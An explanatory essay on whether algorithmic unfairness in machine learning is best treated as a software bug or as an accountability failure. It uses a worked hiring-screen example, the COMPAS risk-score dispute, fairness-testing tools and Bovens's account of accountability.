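# Algorithmic unfairness as a bug or as an accountability failure in machine learning

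## How a learning system comes to discriminate, and two ways to describe it

Algorithmic unfairness, often called "algorithmic bias", is a pattern in which a computer system's output puts people at an unjustified disadvantage because of their race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait. Most research on it concerns learning systems, which get their behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written out by a programmer. Banks use such systems when they decide on loans, and employers use them to sort job applications. The subject reached a wide public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were significantly more likely than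 white defendants to have received a high-risk score.

Some people treat unfair results like this as a bug, or defect, which is a flaw that makes software depart from a requirement (a written or implied statement of what the system must do). Under this defect framing, the job is to find the flaw and correct it. Others use the accountability framing, in which a person or organisation must explain the unfairness, justify it and bear consequences for it. Both framings depend on some account of how the unfairness arose, and it can arise at nearly every step of building the system.

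### From the task to the shortlist

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, so employers, for example, can use software that narrows them to a shortlist. The organisation that builds the software is the developer, and the one that uses it to make decisions is the deployer, though a large employer may be both.

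Before there is any data, the developer must replace a broad goal such as "find good employees" with something narrower that a computer can predict, and the replacement can already favour one group. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) gives the example of a university that wants to predict student success. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a system that defines success by first-year grades will treat them worse than one that uses second-year grades.

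Next, some groups may barely appear in the data. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) cites work showing that a system trained on ImageNet does worse on pictures from under-represented countries for several categories, including "bridegroom". Hiring records have a further gap, because an employer knows how the people it hired turned out but not how the people it rejected would have done. Deleting the column for sex or ethnicity solves little, since names and spoken languages on a CV carry much of the same information.

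The developer also has to pick a label, which is the outcome in the records that the system learns to predict. Personnel files don't directly record who is a good employee, so the developer has to use a substitute, such as length of service or supervisors' ratings. Fabris and colleagues point out that workers who face harassment tend to leave sooner, so a model that learns to favour long service can give lower scores to the groups that suffer harassment. With supervisors' ratings, stereotypes about competence can lower the scores of women and Black employees, and a good personal relationship with the manager can raise scores, which helps employees who resemble the managers.

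Collecting more data can fill a gap in the data, but it doesn't correct a flawed label if the new labels come from the same source. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story about an engineer who finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from human ratings, and it rarely predicts that women are suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes. His model already had enough examples, but the ratings it learned from were a biased proxy for actual qualification, and the new ratings had the same bias.

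Next, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Many procedures count every error equally. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that when one group is much smaller, such a procedure may reduce errors for the majority at the minority's expense. A single model can also fit a group badly because the same measurement means different things in different groups, as seems to be true of a common blood test for diabetes.

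Developers test a model by checking its predictions against records held back from training. This can miss problems because the held-back records usually come from the same source as the training records and have the same faults, and because a single average can hide a bad result for a small group. In two benchmarks that developers used for facial analysis, dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, so a product could fail on most of those images and still score well overall.

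After deployment, people act on the output, sometimes in ways that the developer never tested. Recruiters may look only at the top of a ranking, so a tiny difference in score can decide whether anyone reads an application. The last step is monitoring, which means watching the live system and correcting or retraining it. Retraining on new ratings from the same managers brings back the old slant. Different people often handle these steps. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, observe that bias from the choice of dataset can grow when developers later choose between models.

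### A hiring screen in numbers

Suppose a developer builds a tool to screen job applicants for an employer and trains it on the managers' ratings of past staff. The managers favoured group A over group B. Now 600 people apply.

Group A has 400 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. The screen shortlists 100 Group A applicants, of whom 80 are qualified. Group B has 200 applicants, of whom 100 are qualified. The screen shortlists 25 Group B applicants, of whom 20 are qualified.

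Five measures describe the result. The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here a place on the shortlist. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people the system rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it selects. Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified.

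| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 200/400 = 50% | 100/200 = 50% |
| Selection rate | 100/400 = 25% | 25/200 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 120/200 = 60% | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 20/200 = 10% | 5/100 = 5% |
| Precision | 80/100 = 80% | 20/25 = 80% |

The screen shortlists 40% of qualified applicants from group A but only 20% of those from group B. At group A's rate, it would shortlist 40 of the 100 qualified applicants from B instead of 20, so 20 qualified people miss the shortlist because of the disparity. The screen also shortlists unqualified applicants from B half as often as unqualified applicants from A, so it is stricter with group B whether or not the applicants are qualified.

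Precision does not capture any of this. An employer that looks only at its shortlist finds that four out of five people from each group are qualified, and may well conclude that the screen is fair. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, explain why the measures diverge. Precision sorts people by the decision they received, which the decision-maker can see, while the two error rates sort them by whether they are actually qualified, which is closer to the applicants' viewpoint.

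The COMPAS dispute was similar. ProPublica pointed to unequal false positive rates, and Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that precision was about equal for Black and white defendants. Both were right about the figures. Mitchell and colleagues explain that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no system can equalise precision and both error rates at once. In the hiring case, if only 50 of group B's 200 applicants were qualified and the error rates were the same as for A, the screen would shortlist 20 of the 50 qualified people and 15 of the 150 unqualified ones. Precision for B would then be 20/35, or about 57%, compared with 80% for A.

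But in the example as it stands the base rates are equal, so that excuse doesn't apply. It is arithmetically possible for the screen to shortlist 50 people from B, 40 of them qualified, and every figure in the table would then match group A's. Whether it could find those extra 20 qualified people in practice depends on what information it has about them.

The problem is harder in practice, because the table assumes someone knows who is really qualified, and the developer has only the ratings. Suppose a test file has the same make-up as the applicant pool, and its ratings are correct except that managers marked 50 of B's 100 qualified people as poor. Suppose also that the screen turns down all 50. According to the ratings, group B now has only 50 qualified people. The screen finds 20 of them and misses 30, a false negative rate of 60%, the same as for group A. Precision is still 80% in both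 groups. The selection rate for B is half that for A, but so is the base rate according to the ratings, so the gap appears to reflect a real difference between the applicants. A conscientious developer could compare the groups on all of these measures and find nothing that looks wrong.

### The same result, described twice

Someone who adopts the defect framing asks what departs from the requirement and how to correct it. The answer depends on the requirement. The screen passes if the employer asked only that three quarters of the shortlist be qualified. But if qualified applicants must have the same chance whichever group they belong to, the screen falls short by 20 percentage points, and whatever causes the shortfall is a fairness bug, meaning a flaw that makes a system fail to meet its fairness conditions. Fazelpour and Danks similarly define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation relative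 to some norm or standard, and they stress that choosing the standard takes a value judgement.

Once there is a requirement, the investigation is fairly ordinary engineering. More records from group B probably won't help, because the fault is in the ratings. The developer might replace the ratings with something that depends less on managers' opinions, such as scores on a sample of real work, then retrain the screen and measure the false negative rates again. The work is finished when the gap closes or falls within the requirement's tolerance.

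Someone who adopts the accountability framing asks who must explain the same 80%, to whom, and with what consequences. Somebody decided to treat managers' ratings as the measure of merit, and somebody at the employer agreed to let the screen turn people away. Cooper and colleagues build on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor, who must answer for something, and a forum, which has the standing to question and judge the actor. In the hiring case, the actor might be the employer, and the forum might be a rejected applicant or a regulator. The developer might in turn have to justify the choice of label to the employer. The consequences could be as mild as rerunning the hiring round or as serious as a penalty.

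Answering one of these questions can leave the other unanswered. The developer could replace the label and release a corrected screen, and the qualified people from group B whom the old screen turned down would never hear about it. Or the employer could give a full public account, compensate the applicants, and keep using the same screen because nobody had found a better label. Both questions apply to this case, but people disagree about which should come first and which gets dropped once the other is answered.

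Cooper and colleagues think the field has mostly dropped accountability. They write that much technical work on fairness has tried to develop training algorithms that can cope with biased data "instead of treating unfairness as an aspect of accountability". They also credit that work with raising expectations of developers at a time when the profession could have dismissed unfairness as an unavoidable property of machine learning. Birhane reports a harsher criticism, that technical fixes for historical and social problems blur responsibility and that the phrase "algorithmic bias" makes harm look like an accidental side effect.

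There is a case for asking the defect question first, because nobody can fairly judge the choice of label in the hiring case until someone has established that the label, and not a shortage of records, produced the gap. But answering the defect question also depends on accountability. The false negative rate concerns people the employer never met, and measuring it takes effort and money. An employer that owes no one an explanation has little reason to find out how many of the people it rejected were qualified.

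## When unfairness counts as a bug

A payroll program should pay overtime after 40 hours, but a programmer has typed 45. The 40-hour rule is the requirement, and the wrong number is the flaw. The failure occurs the first time someone works 42 hours in a week and gets no overtime. Until then, the program pays everyone correctly. Without the requirement, 45 would not be a flaw, because nothing in the code itself makes it wrong.

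In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to unfairness. They define a fairness bug as any flaw that makes a system less fair than it was required to be. In the hiring example, the employer might require that the false negative rates of groups A and B differ by no more than five percentage points. The failure is then the gap between 80% and 60%, and the flaw is in the managers' ratings that the developer used as labels.

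Chen and colleagues add that the required conditions depend on which definition of fairness the developers adopt. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results, while group fairness compares whole groups. For example, statistical parity requires equal selection rates, equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates, and equalised odds requires both equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. Developers who use a group definition also have to set a threshold for how large a gap matters, because two groups hardly ever match exactly. The same screen could therefore have a fairness bug under one team's definition or threshold and none under another's.

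Some software engineers think that unfairness is a defect whatever the developers' ethical views. *Fairway* (2020) credits Angell and colleagues with the view that fairness is part of software quality, so unfair software is poor software. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness measures record how much worse a system performs for one group than for another, and that performance and consistency already appear in the standard lists of what makes software good, some of them decades old. They conclude that bias "represents a defect". Their repair relabels some training records of successful people from the favoured group as members of the other group, to weaken the link between group and success. Over ten benchmark tasks, this raised the true positive rate (the share of deserving people who get the favourable result) in disadvantaged groups by 17.5%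 on average.

The argument gives engineers a reason to care about gaps between groups, but it doesn't establish which gaps matter. Precision is also a measure of performance, and the hiring screen has the same precision for groups A and B.

### How fairness testing works

Before testing, engineers have to state the fairness condition precisely enough for a computer to check. "The screen should be fair to group B" is too vague, so they might instead require that the false negative rates differ by no more than five points.

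The engineers use the condition to derive an oracle, the rule that decides whether a test has passed. In ordinary testing, the oracle can check a single output, such as the sum the payroll program pays for 42 hours. A single rejection can't show that the hiring screen is unfair, so its oracle has to compare outputs for a pair of people or for whole groups. The engineers sample inputs from real records or generate them, then run the software, look for violations, and judge whether the tests were thorough enough. They record any violation in a bug report, which helps them reproduce the problem, find the flaw and repair it. They test again after the repair and keep checking the software on new inputs once it is in use.

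The flaw can be harder to find than the failure it causes. The hiring gap shows up in the screen's decisions, but its cause is in the ratings, and a recruiter's web page that displays only the top 20 names might widen it. Most of the techniques that Chen and colleagues surveyed examine the trained model. Some examine the data, including the labels, but they found no work that tested the parts around the model, such as user interfaces, for fairness bugs.

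*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that runs one of the best-known tests for discrimination in software. The test requires no record of who is really qualified. Themis generates a random applicant, runs the software, then changes only the protected attribute, such as race or sex, and runs the software again. If the decision changes, that applicant counts as a case of discrimination. The score is the share of applicants counted this way, and Themis keeps sampling until the margin of error is small enough. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 3,500 generated applicants.

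This test can catch unfairness that comparing selection rates misses. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The selection rates are identical, but the bank treats the two groups differently. The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested 20 versions of eight decision systems. One of these used a method designed to avoid gender discrimination. Its selection rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, yet changing the gender flipped the decision for 11.27% of applicants, and changing the race flipped it for 38.4%. These are shares of possible applicants, some of them very unlikely, because Themis draws applicants at random from everything the input form allows. The rates among a bank's real customers could be quite different.

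The test also cannot detect racial discrimination by software that never reads race, because changing the race then never changes the decision. In 2016 Amazon used software to decide which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. The software did not use race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often while including every neighbourhood around them, because race was correlated with the information it did use. The hiring screen could have the same problem. If the developer has deleted the column for group membership, Themis will give the screen a perfect score even though it still turns down 80% of the qualified people in B.

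*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by changing both the protected attribute and whatever depends on it. Its example is a small hiring program that uses only years of experience and college rank, where a lower rank is better. The program hires anyone whose years minus rank is more than −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to a person's college rank. An applicant with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16 scores −3, so the program hires her. If she had belonged to the other group, her college would have ranked 21, and the program would have rejected her with a score of −8. The decision flipped in this way for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants.

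Akash and colleagues then located the bug by fitting simple rules that describe where the flips occur, such as a narrow band of middling rank and experience. They used the rules as guardrails, which can either block an automatic decision and pass the case to a person or change the result. This cut the flips from 2,250 to 2. On neural networks, where nobody knows the true cause in advance, guardrails removed 40% to 70% of the flips.

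But somebody had to specify for the tool that ethnicity affects college rank, and that an employer shouldn't penalize an applicant for the resulting difference in rank. An employer who thinks college rank is a fair measure of merit would keep the rank fixed, change only the ethnicity, and find no bug.

### One screen, two verdicts

The hiring screen meets a requirement of equal precision but misses a requirement of equal false negative rates by 20 points. The two requirements don't conflict here, so the employer could insist on both. When base rates differ, though, adding a third requirement can make it impossible to meet all three.

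Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains this with an identity that links the measures. She was writing about tools that predict reoffending, but it holds for any yes-or-no decision. With p for the base rate, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula for the false positive rate comes from counting people. In a group of N applicants, pN are qualified, and the screen selects pN × (1 − FNR) of them. If precision (PPV) is 80%, the screen selects one unqualified person for every four qualified ones, and in general this ratio is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the number of qualified people selected by this ratio gives the number of unqualified people selected. Dividing that by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

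For group A in the hiring example, p is 50%, so the first term is 1. The second term is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the third is 0.4. The product is 0.10, which matches the 10% in the earlier table. For group B, the third term is 0.2 instead, so the product is 0.05, or 5%.

Now let only 30% of group B be qualified, which means 60 of its 200 applicants. Suppose the employer wants B to have the same precision as A (80%) and the same false negative rate (60%). The first term falls to 0.3/0.7, and the false positive rate comes out at about 4.3%, against 10% for A. No cleverness in the design of the screen can change this. The employer can match A on any two of the three measures but not on all of them:

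| What B shares with A | Qualified people shortlisted from B | Unqualified people shortlisted from B | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negative rate | 24 | 6 | 80% | 60% | 4.3% |
| Both error rates | 24 | 14 | 63% | 60% | 10% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 56 | 14 | 80% | 6.7% | 10% |

The last row is mathematically possible, but the screen would have to select 56 of the 60 qualified people in B and only 80 of the 200 in A. The only real solution is a screen that never selects an unqualified person, because its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. Screens that predict how people will behave years later will not achieve this.

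If a developer delivers the screen in the first row, a tester who requires equal false positive rates will report a bug. The developer can fix it by switching to the screen in the second row, but then a tester who checks precision will report a new bug.

### The COMPAS dispute

This happened with COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained scores for people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or higher as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Being selected is a disadvantage here, and a false positive is someone who scored 5 or higher but did not reoffend.

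| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe analysed the same data, and equivant, the company behind the Northpointe software, "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. The defence was that COMPAS has equal precision, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. Chouldechova confirms that this is approximately true at the cut-offs that matter. She also shows that the error rates are unequal at every cut-off anyone had proposed, and that some imbalance is unavoidable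 given the base rates.

If COMPAS had exactly the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as it has for Black defendants, the identity gives a false positive rate of 27.5% for white defendants, still far below the 44.8% for Black defendants. So most of the gap that ProPublica reported would remain even if Northpointe's requirement held perfectly and the false negative rates matched.

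Both sides relied on the same flawed records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its two-year dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the error rates, but it does affect precision, the measure Northpointe favoured. Also, "reoffended" in these records means "was arrested or charged again". If police watch one group more closely, the difference in base rates may partly reflect policing, much as the managers' ratings understated how many people in group B were qualified.

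Chouldechova also considers how unequal error rates affect people. If a higher score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, Black defendants who don't reoffend get a larger average penalty than white defendants who don't, and the difference is that amount times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a penalty of ten extra months, the difference is about two months. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help in staying out of trouble, where a higher score may be a benefit. The same software with the same error rates could wrong Black defendants in one county and do them no harm in another, so the requirement can't come from the software alone.

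### Who decides what the requirement is

One can argue from the defect framing to the accountability framing. Something is a bug only if it violates a requirement, and someone chose that requirement or let it stand by default. Technique cannot make the choice, because the identity shows which conditions are incompatible but not which to drop. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Someone must therefore answer for the decision behind a verdict of "bug" or "no bug".

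I think the last step needs a premise that the others don't supply.

The choice of a fairness requirement determines who will bear the errors, and the defendants and job applicants who bear them had no part in it. This makes it different from the many choices that software developers don't have to justify, such as the colour of a button. When an error may keep someone in jail, it is hard to deny that developers have a duty to explain their choice, although a person could deny this and still accept the rest of the argument.

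Sometimes the developer has no fairness requirement to choose, because the law has already fixed it. Chouldechova mentions that laws or regulations may require employers to hire from different groups in equal proportion, and Galhotra and colleagues suggest that governments may need to set non-discrimination requirements for software before mandating its use in the justice system. If a statute capped the gap in false negative rates at five percentage points, finding a fairness bug in the hiring screen would be as routine as finding a wrong number in the payroll program. Legislators would have to defend the choice of cap, and the developer would have to answer only for meeting it.

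Professional standards work in a similar way, though with less authority. Calibration, meaning that a given score carries the same likelihood of reoffending in every group, is a widely accepted standard of fairness in educational and psychological testing. COMPAS roughly meets it, so Northpointe's defenders could say that they were following established practice rather than picking a convenient measure after the fact. That is a reasonable justification for choosing calibration, but it doesn't show that the standard suits a bail hearing. Calibration helps a judge interpret a score, but a defendant who was never going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

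Ordinary expectations pose a bigger problem for the argument. A smile detector should work on women even if nobody wrote that down as a requirement. If it misses far more smiles from women than from men, it fails any requirement a sensible person would propose, so it matters little who chose the requirement. The argument matters most where a system can meet one plausible requirement and fail another, as with COMPAS and the hiring screen.

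Another objection is that, even if somebody has to choose, they need a justification for choosing for everyone else. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that when people call an algorithm biased in a law, a guideline or a campaign, they are demanding that someone fix it, restrict its use or compensate its victims. On this view, the demand is permissible only if no one could reasonably disagree with it, and otherwise it amounts to pushing people around. For example, a bank's algorithm might lend less often to an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority do worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people see an accurate forecast and others see a system that makes an injustice worse, and which of them is right depends on contested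 theories of justice.

The paper does allow for some verdicts that everyone should accept. Trained graders detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease. Suppose an algorithm detects 97% of them in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian will object to the gap, but someone who thinks justice means enough for everybody needn't, since both groups are better off than before. If the algorithm detected only 89% in the first group, it would fall below the standard of care, the practice that patients can expect of competent professionals. The paper holds that even a libertarian would then have to condemn it, because patients who trusted their doctor to provide that standard would have been deceived.

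This objection supports the claim that technique can't settle the requirement, but it limits who may impose one. A chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use imposes nothing on outsiders, so the employer in the hiring example is free to require equal false negative rates and treat the gap as a bug. A regulator would need a stronger case. But when reasonable theories disagree, the least demanding one prevails. If one reasonable theory permits the hiring screen, the screen stays, and 80 qualified people from group B miss the shortlist instead of the 60 who would miss it at group A's rate. They could reasonably ask why the burden of proof is on them.

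### Whether software can malfunction at all

Some philosophers of computing doubt that software itself ever malfunctions. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) distinguish two ways an artefact can malfunction. It dysfunctions when it can't do what it is supposed to do, like a screwdriver with a worn tip. It misfunctions when it does its job but also has avoidable harmful effects, like an oven that cooks well but damages the kitchen floor.

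A worn screwdriver is worse than other screwdrivers of the same design. They argue that a copy of a program cannot be worse than other copies, because all copies behave alike on sound hardware. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, every copy will add them perfectly. The code follows its design, and the designer alone is responsible for the mistake. In 2008, every copy of an update to the online game *EVE Online* contained a design error. The update used a file name that the operating system needed for starting up, and several thousand computers would no longer start.

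The hiring screen fits this account well. The developer specified a system that predicts managers' ratings, and it may predict them accurately. The mistake is the mismatch between that specification and the employer's intention, which was to find good employees. Fresco and Primiero (2013) had already argued in *Miscomputation* that malfunction is only one kind of computing error, and that errors can arise at various levels of design and implementation. Calling unfairness a bug therefore suggests that someone made a mistake, and is not by itself a reason to stop asking who.

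Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole software design can misfunction, but only if a comparable design could do the same job without the harmful effect. They don't count exhaust fumes as a malfunction of a petrol car, since a petrol engine can't run without them, but they expect that attitudes may change as clean cars become available at similar cost. By this test, the gap in the original hiring example may well be a misfunction, because a screen trained on work samples might avoid it. The 4.3% false positive rate in the later example is not a misfunction as long as the employer insists on equal precision and equal false negative rates. With better methods of repair, some unfairness that developers now regard as unavoidable would become a malfunction.

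They add in a footnote that a requirement may be recognized only after a program is in use. Testers overlook a case, users run into it, and the developers fix the program and add the case to the specification. Everyone agrees only afterwards that the old version was faulty. So an employer who never thought about false negative rates can't rule out a fairness bug by pointing to the original contract, although someone still has to decide that the new requirement belongs in the specification.

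If all software failures are design errors, software engineers carry heavier responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) resist this account partly for this reason. They think it rests on two false assumptions. The first is that engineers have complete control over what a machine does, when modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The second is that software is self-contained, when many people and processes have a hand in creating and running it. Software can therefore perform badly even though the hardware is sound and nobody made a design error. De Haas and Houkes conclude that questions about what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally have no single clear answer.

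Their point is especially strong for learning systems, where the developer never writes the rule that turns people down. In the hiring example, the system learned the rule from ratings by managers the developer may never have met. The employer knew the managers but may never have looked at how they rated the two groups. Still, the developer chose to train on those ratings and could have asked where they came from. The employer could have checked them before handing them over.

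## What accountability requires

Politicians and companies often use "accountable" to mean little more than "trustworthy". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens compares the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and offers a definition narrow enough to check. An actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition fits an employer with a hiring screen equally well.

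The definition leaves out several things that people call accountability. An employer that posts its selection rates on a website is transparent, but nobody in particular has to examine the figures, and the employer doesn't have to answer anyone who does. Asking job seekers for advice before buying the screen may be wise, but it is consultation, because an account is about what the actor has already done.

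Scholars disagree about the last part of the definition, that the actor may face consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of a penalty separates a real account from information the actor chooses to share. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman who can't punish anyone may still win redress for people, and because a forum may approve of what it finds. The consequence may be a fine, a resignation or only the discomfort of explaining oneself on television. It only has to be possible, so a regulator that investigates the hiring screen and clears the employer has still held the employer to account.

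Bovens lists five kinds of forum: political bodies such as parliaments, courts, administrative bodies such as auditors, professional peers, and social groups such as charities and clients. These forums apply different standards, so an organisation can satisfy one forum but not another. For example, an auditor might look only at precision, while rejected applicants ask about false negative rates.

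### Who, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances

Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from Bovens that anyone who sets up an accountability arrangement has to settle. For the hiring screen, the answers might be these:

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who is accountable? | The employer, which let the screen turn people away |
| For what? | Turning down 80% of the qualified people in group B, compared with 60% in group A |
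| To whom? | The rejected applicants, and a regulator that acts for them |
| Under which circumstances? | When the gap exceeds five percentage points, the employer must explain it in writing and answer questions |

*Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) quotes a definition by Maranke Wieringa, who applied Bovens's ideas to algorithms. Under this definition, several actors may owe accounts to several forums, and each account may cover all or part of a system. For instance, the developer's account to the employer might cover only the choice of label.

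*Algorithmic Accountability in Context* describes an approach in computer science that assumes an actor must have caused a harm to be accountable for it. Its users draw diagrams of what affects what, and only someone connected to the outcome in the diagram can be accountable. The article's example is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat inside. In one diagram the driver can change the car's path, but in another the driver has no influence on it and so cannot be accountable.

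Cooper and colleagues think an accountable actor may also be someone who did not directly cause the harm but has the money to compensate people, the knowledge to explain what happened, or a senior position. This broader view seems more useful for organisations. A chief executive who joined the employer last month had no part in choosing the label, but she can open the files and order a new hiring round. It would be unfair to fire her for the earlier round, so the consequences she faces should depend partly on what she did.

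Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. He considers the individual approach the most morally adequate, but it is also the hardest to carry out because outsiders can rarely tell who did what.

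### Blame and liability

Accountability is easy to confuse with blame. On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, blaming someone for a harm requires showing that they were at fault, meaning that their conduct fell below the standard others could rightly expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out his three conditions: the person's act caused the harm; the person intentionally or carelessly made harm inappropriately likely by that act; and the harm was of the kind the act made likely.

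Suppose the developer of the hiring screen never asked how managers had arrived at their ratings. This omission helped cause the gap, was careless, and made unfair rejections likely, so all three conditions hold. Suppose instead that the developer skipped a security review to release the screen a month early, and the screen turned down a qualified woman during that month. Skipping the review contributed to her rejection and was careless, but the danger it created was a data leak, so the third condition fails.

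Someone may owe an explanation even when nobody was at fault. The developer might have checked the ratings as carefully as anyone in the field would and still missed the slant. The rejected applicants would then have no one to blame, but they could reasonably ask the employer what happened and what it will do now.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty, and for some products it exists without any fault. Helen Nissenbaum, who in the 1990s described four barriers to accountability in computing, advises keeping accountability separate from liability to compensate. For example, an insurer could pay every rejected applicant and close the case before anyone learned that the ratings were biased.

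The philosopher Gary Watson distinguishes attributability from accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone who brought it about. Accountability also requires a social setting in which people demand certain conduct of one another and react badly when they don't get it. A manager's unfair ratings are attributable to him even if nobody else reads them, but he becomes accountable for them once other people are entitled to demand fair ratings from him. Cooper and colleagues use this idea to connect blame with Bovens's definition of accountability. A person who causes harm through their own fault almost always counts as an accountable actor, and a person who suffers such harm almost always belongs in the forum.

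*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes "responsibility practices", meaning ordinary praise and blame, which vary from one setting to another, from "accountability frameworks", meaning organised systems of rules that reward or punish particular behaviour. It argues that frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary praise and blame cannot. For instance, an employer could require a named manager to approve every training label and answer questions about it within two weeks. Applicants would then get an answer without first having to prove that somebody behaved badly.

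### "Not her job"

Finding one culprit also tends to excuse everyone else. Gotterbarn (2001), building on the philosopher John Ladd, calls the search for whom to blame and whom to excuse "negative responsibility". He contrasts it with "positive responsibility", the duty to consider how one's actions affect others. Several people can have this duty at once, to different degrees, even if none of them directly caused the harm.

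Gotterbarn's main example is a government accounting system. A manager called Jim knows where the old system wastes money, but he doesn't know the clerks' daily routine. He hires Fred's company to build a cheaper system, and Fred asks an engineer, Joanne, to design the screens. Her screens contain every field in the requirements, and the system passes its acceptance test. But the fields are in a different order from the clerks' paper forms, so the clerks have to jump back and forth between screens to enter a single form. They complain, and the government returns to the expensive old system.

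Joanne could reply that it was not her job to get copies of the forms. Ladd calls this "task responsibility", because it confines responsibility to one narrowly defined task. An engineer asked to predict managers' ratings could likewise reply that the origin of the ratings is a matter for the personnel department. Gotterbarn holds Joanne responsible, but he thinks Fred is more responsible because Fred knew that Jim's knowledge was limited. Joanne and Fred also have a duty to prevent similar failures in future.

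This describes how teams go wrong better than blaming one person does. But Gotterbarn overstates what it can do. He says the computing disasters he lists, some of them fatal, would clearly not have occurred if practitioners had adopted positive responsibility. He doesn't show this, and conscientious people also miss faults. Positive responsibility also involves no forum, so a developer may care a great deal about applicants and never have to explain anything to one.

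### Two employers

An accountability failure occurs when conduct calls for an answer and at least one element is missing: an actor who must answer, a forum that can question and judge, an explanation, or the possibility of consequences. It can occur without an unfair result, and vice versa.

Suppose two employers, Alder and Birch, each used the hiring screen on the 600 applicants in the original example. Alder's engineers notice the gap and close it by training the screen on work samples instead of managers' ratings, but Alder tells nobody. Birch hasn't yet found a better label, so its screen is unchanged. But it publishes its error rates and explains where they come from, lets rejected applicants appeal to a panel that can put them back on the shortlist, and pays compensation.

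| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people from B shortlisted in the next round, before appeals | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Explanation for the last round | None | Published |
| Forum | None | Appeal panel |
| Consequences | None | Changed decisions and compensation |

Alder's new screen treats the two groups equally, but Alder has still failed to be accountable for the old one. Birch has met the conditions of accountability but still produces an unfair result. A qualified job seeker from group B would do better to apply to Alder, though someone Alder's old screen has already rejected would be better off if Birch had rejected them instead.

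Alder's silence also affects people outside the company. Bovens points out that public accounts teach others in a similar position what works and what doesn't. Other employers that trained screens on managers' ratings could learn from Birch's figures, but they never hear about Alder's correction. If a later version of Alder's screen brought the gap back, nobody outside the company would have any reason to look for it.

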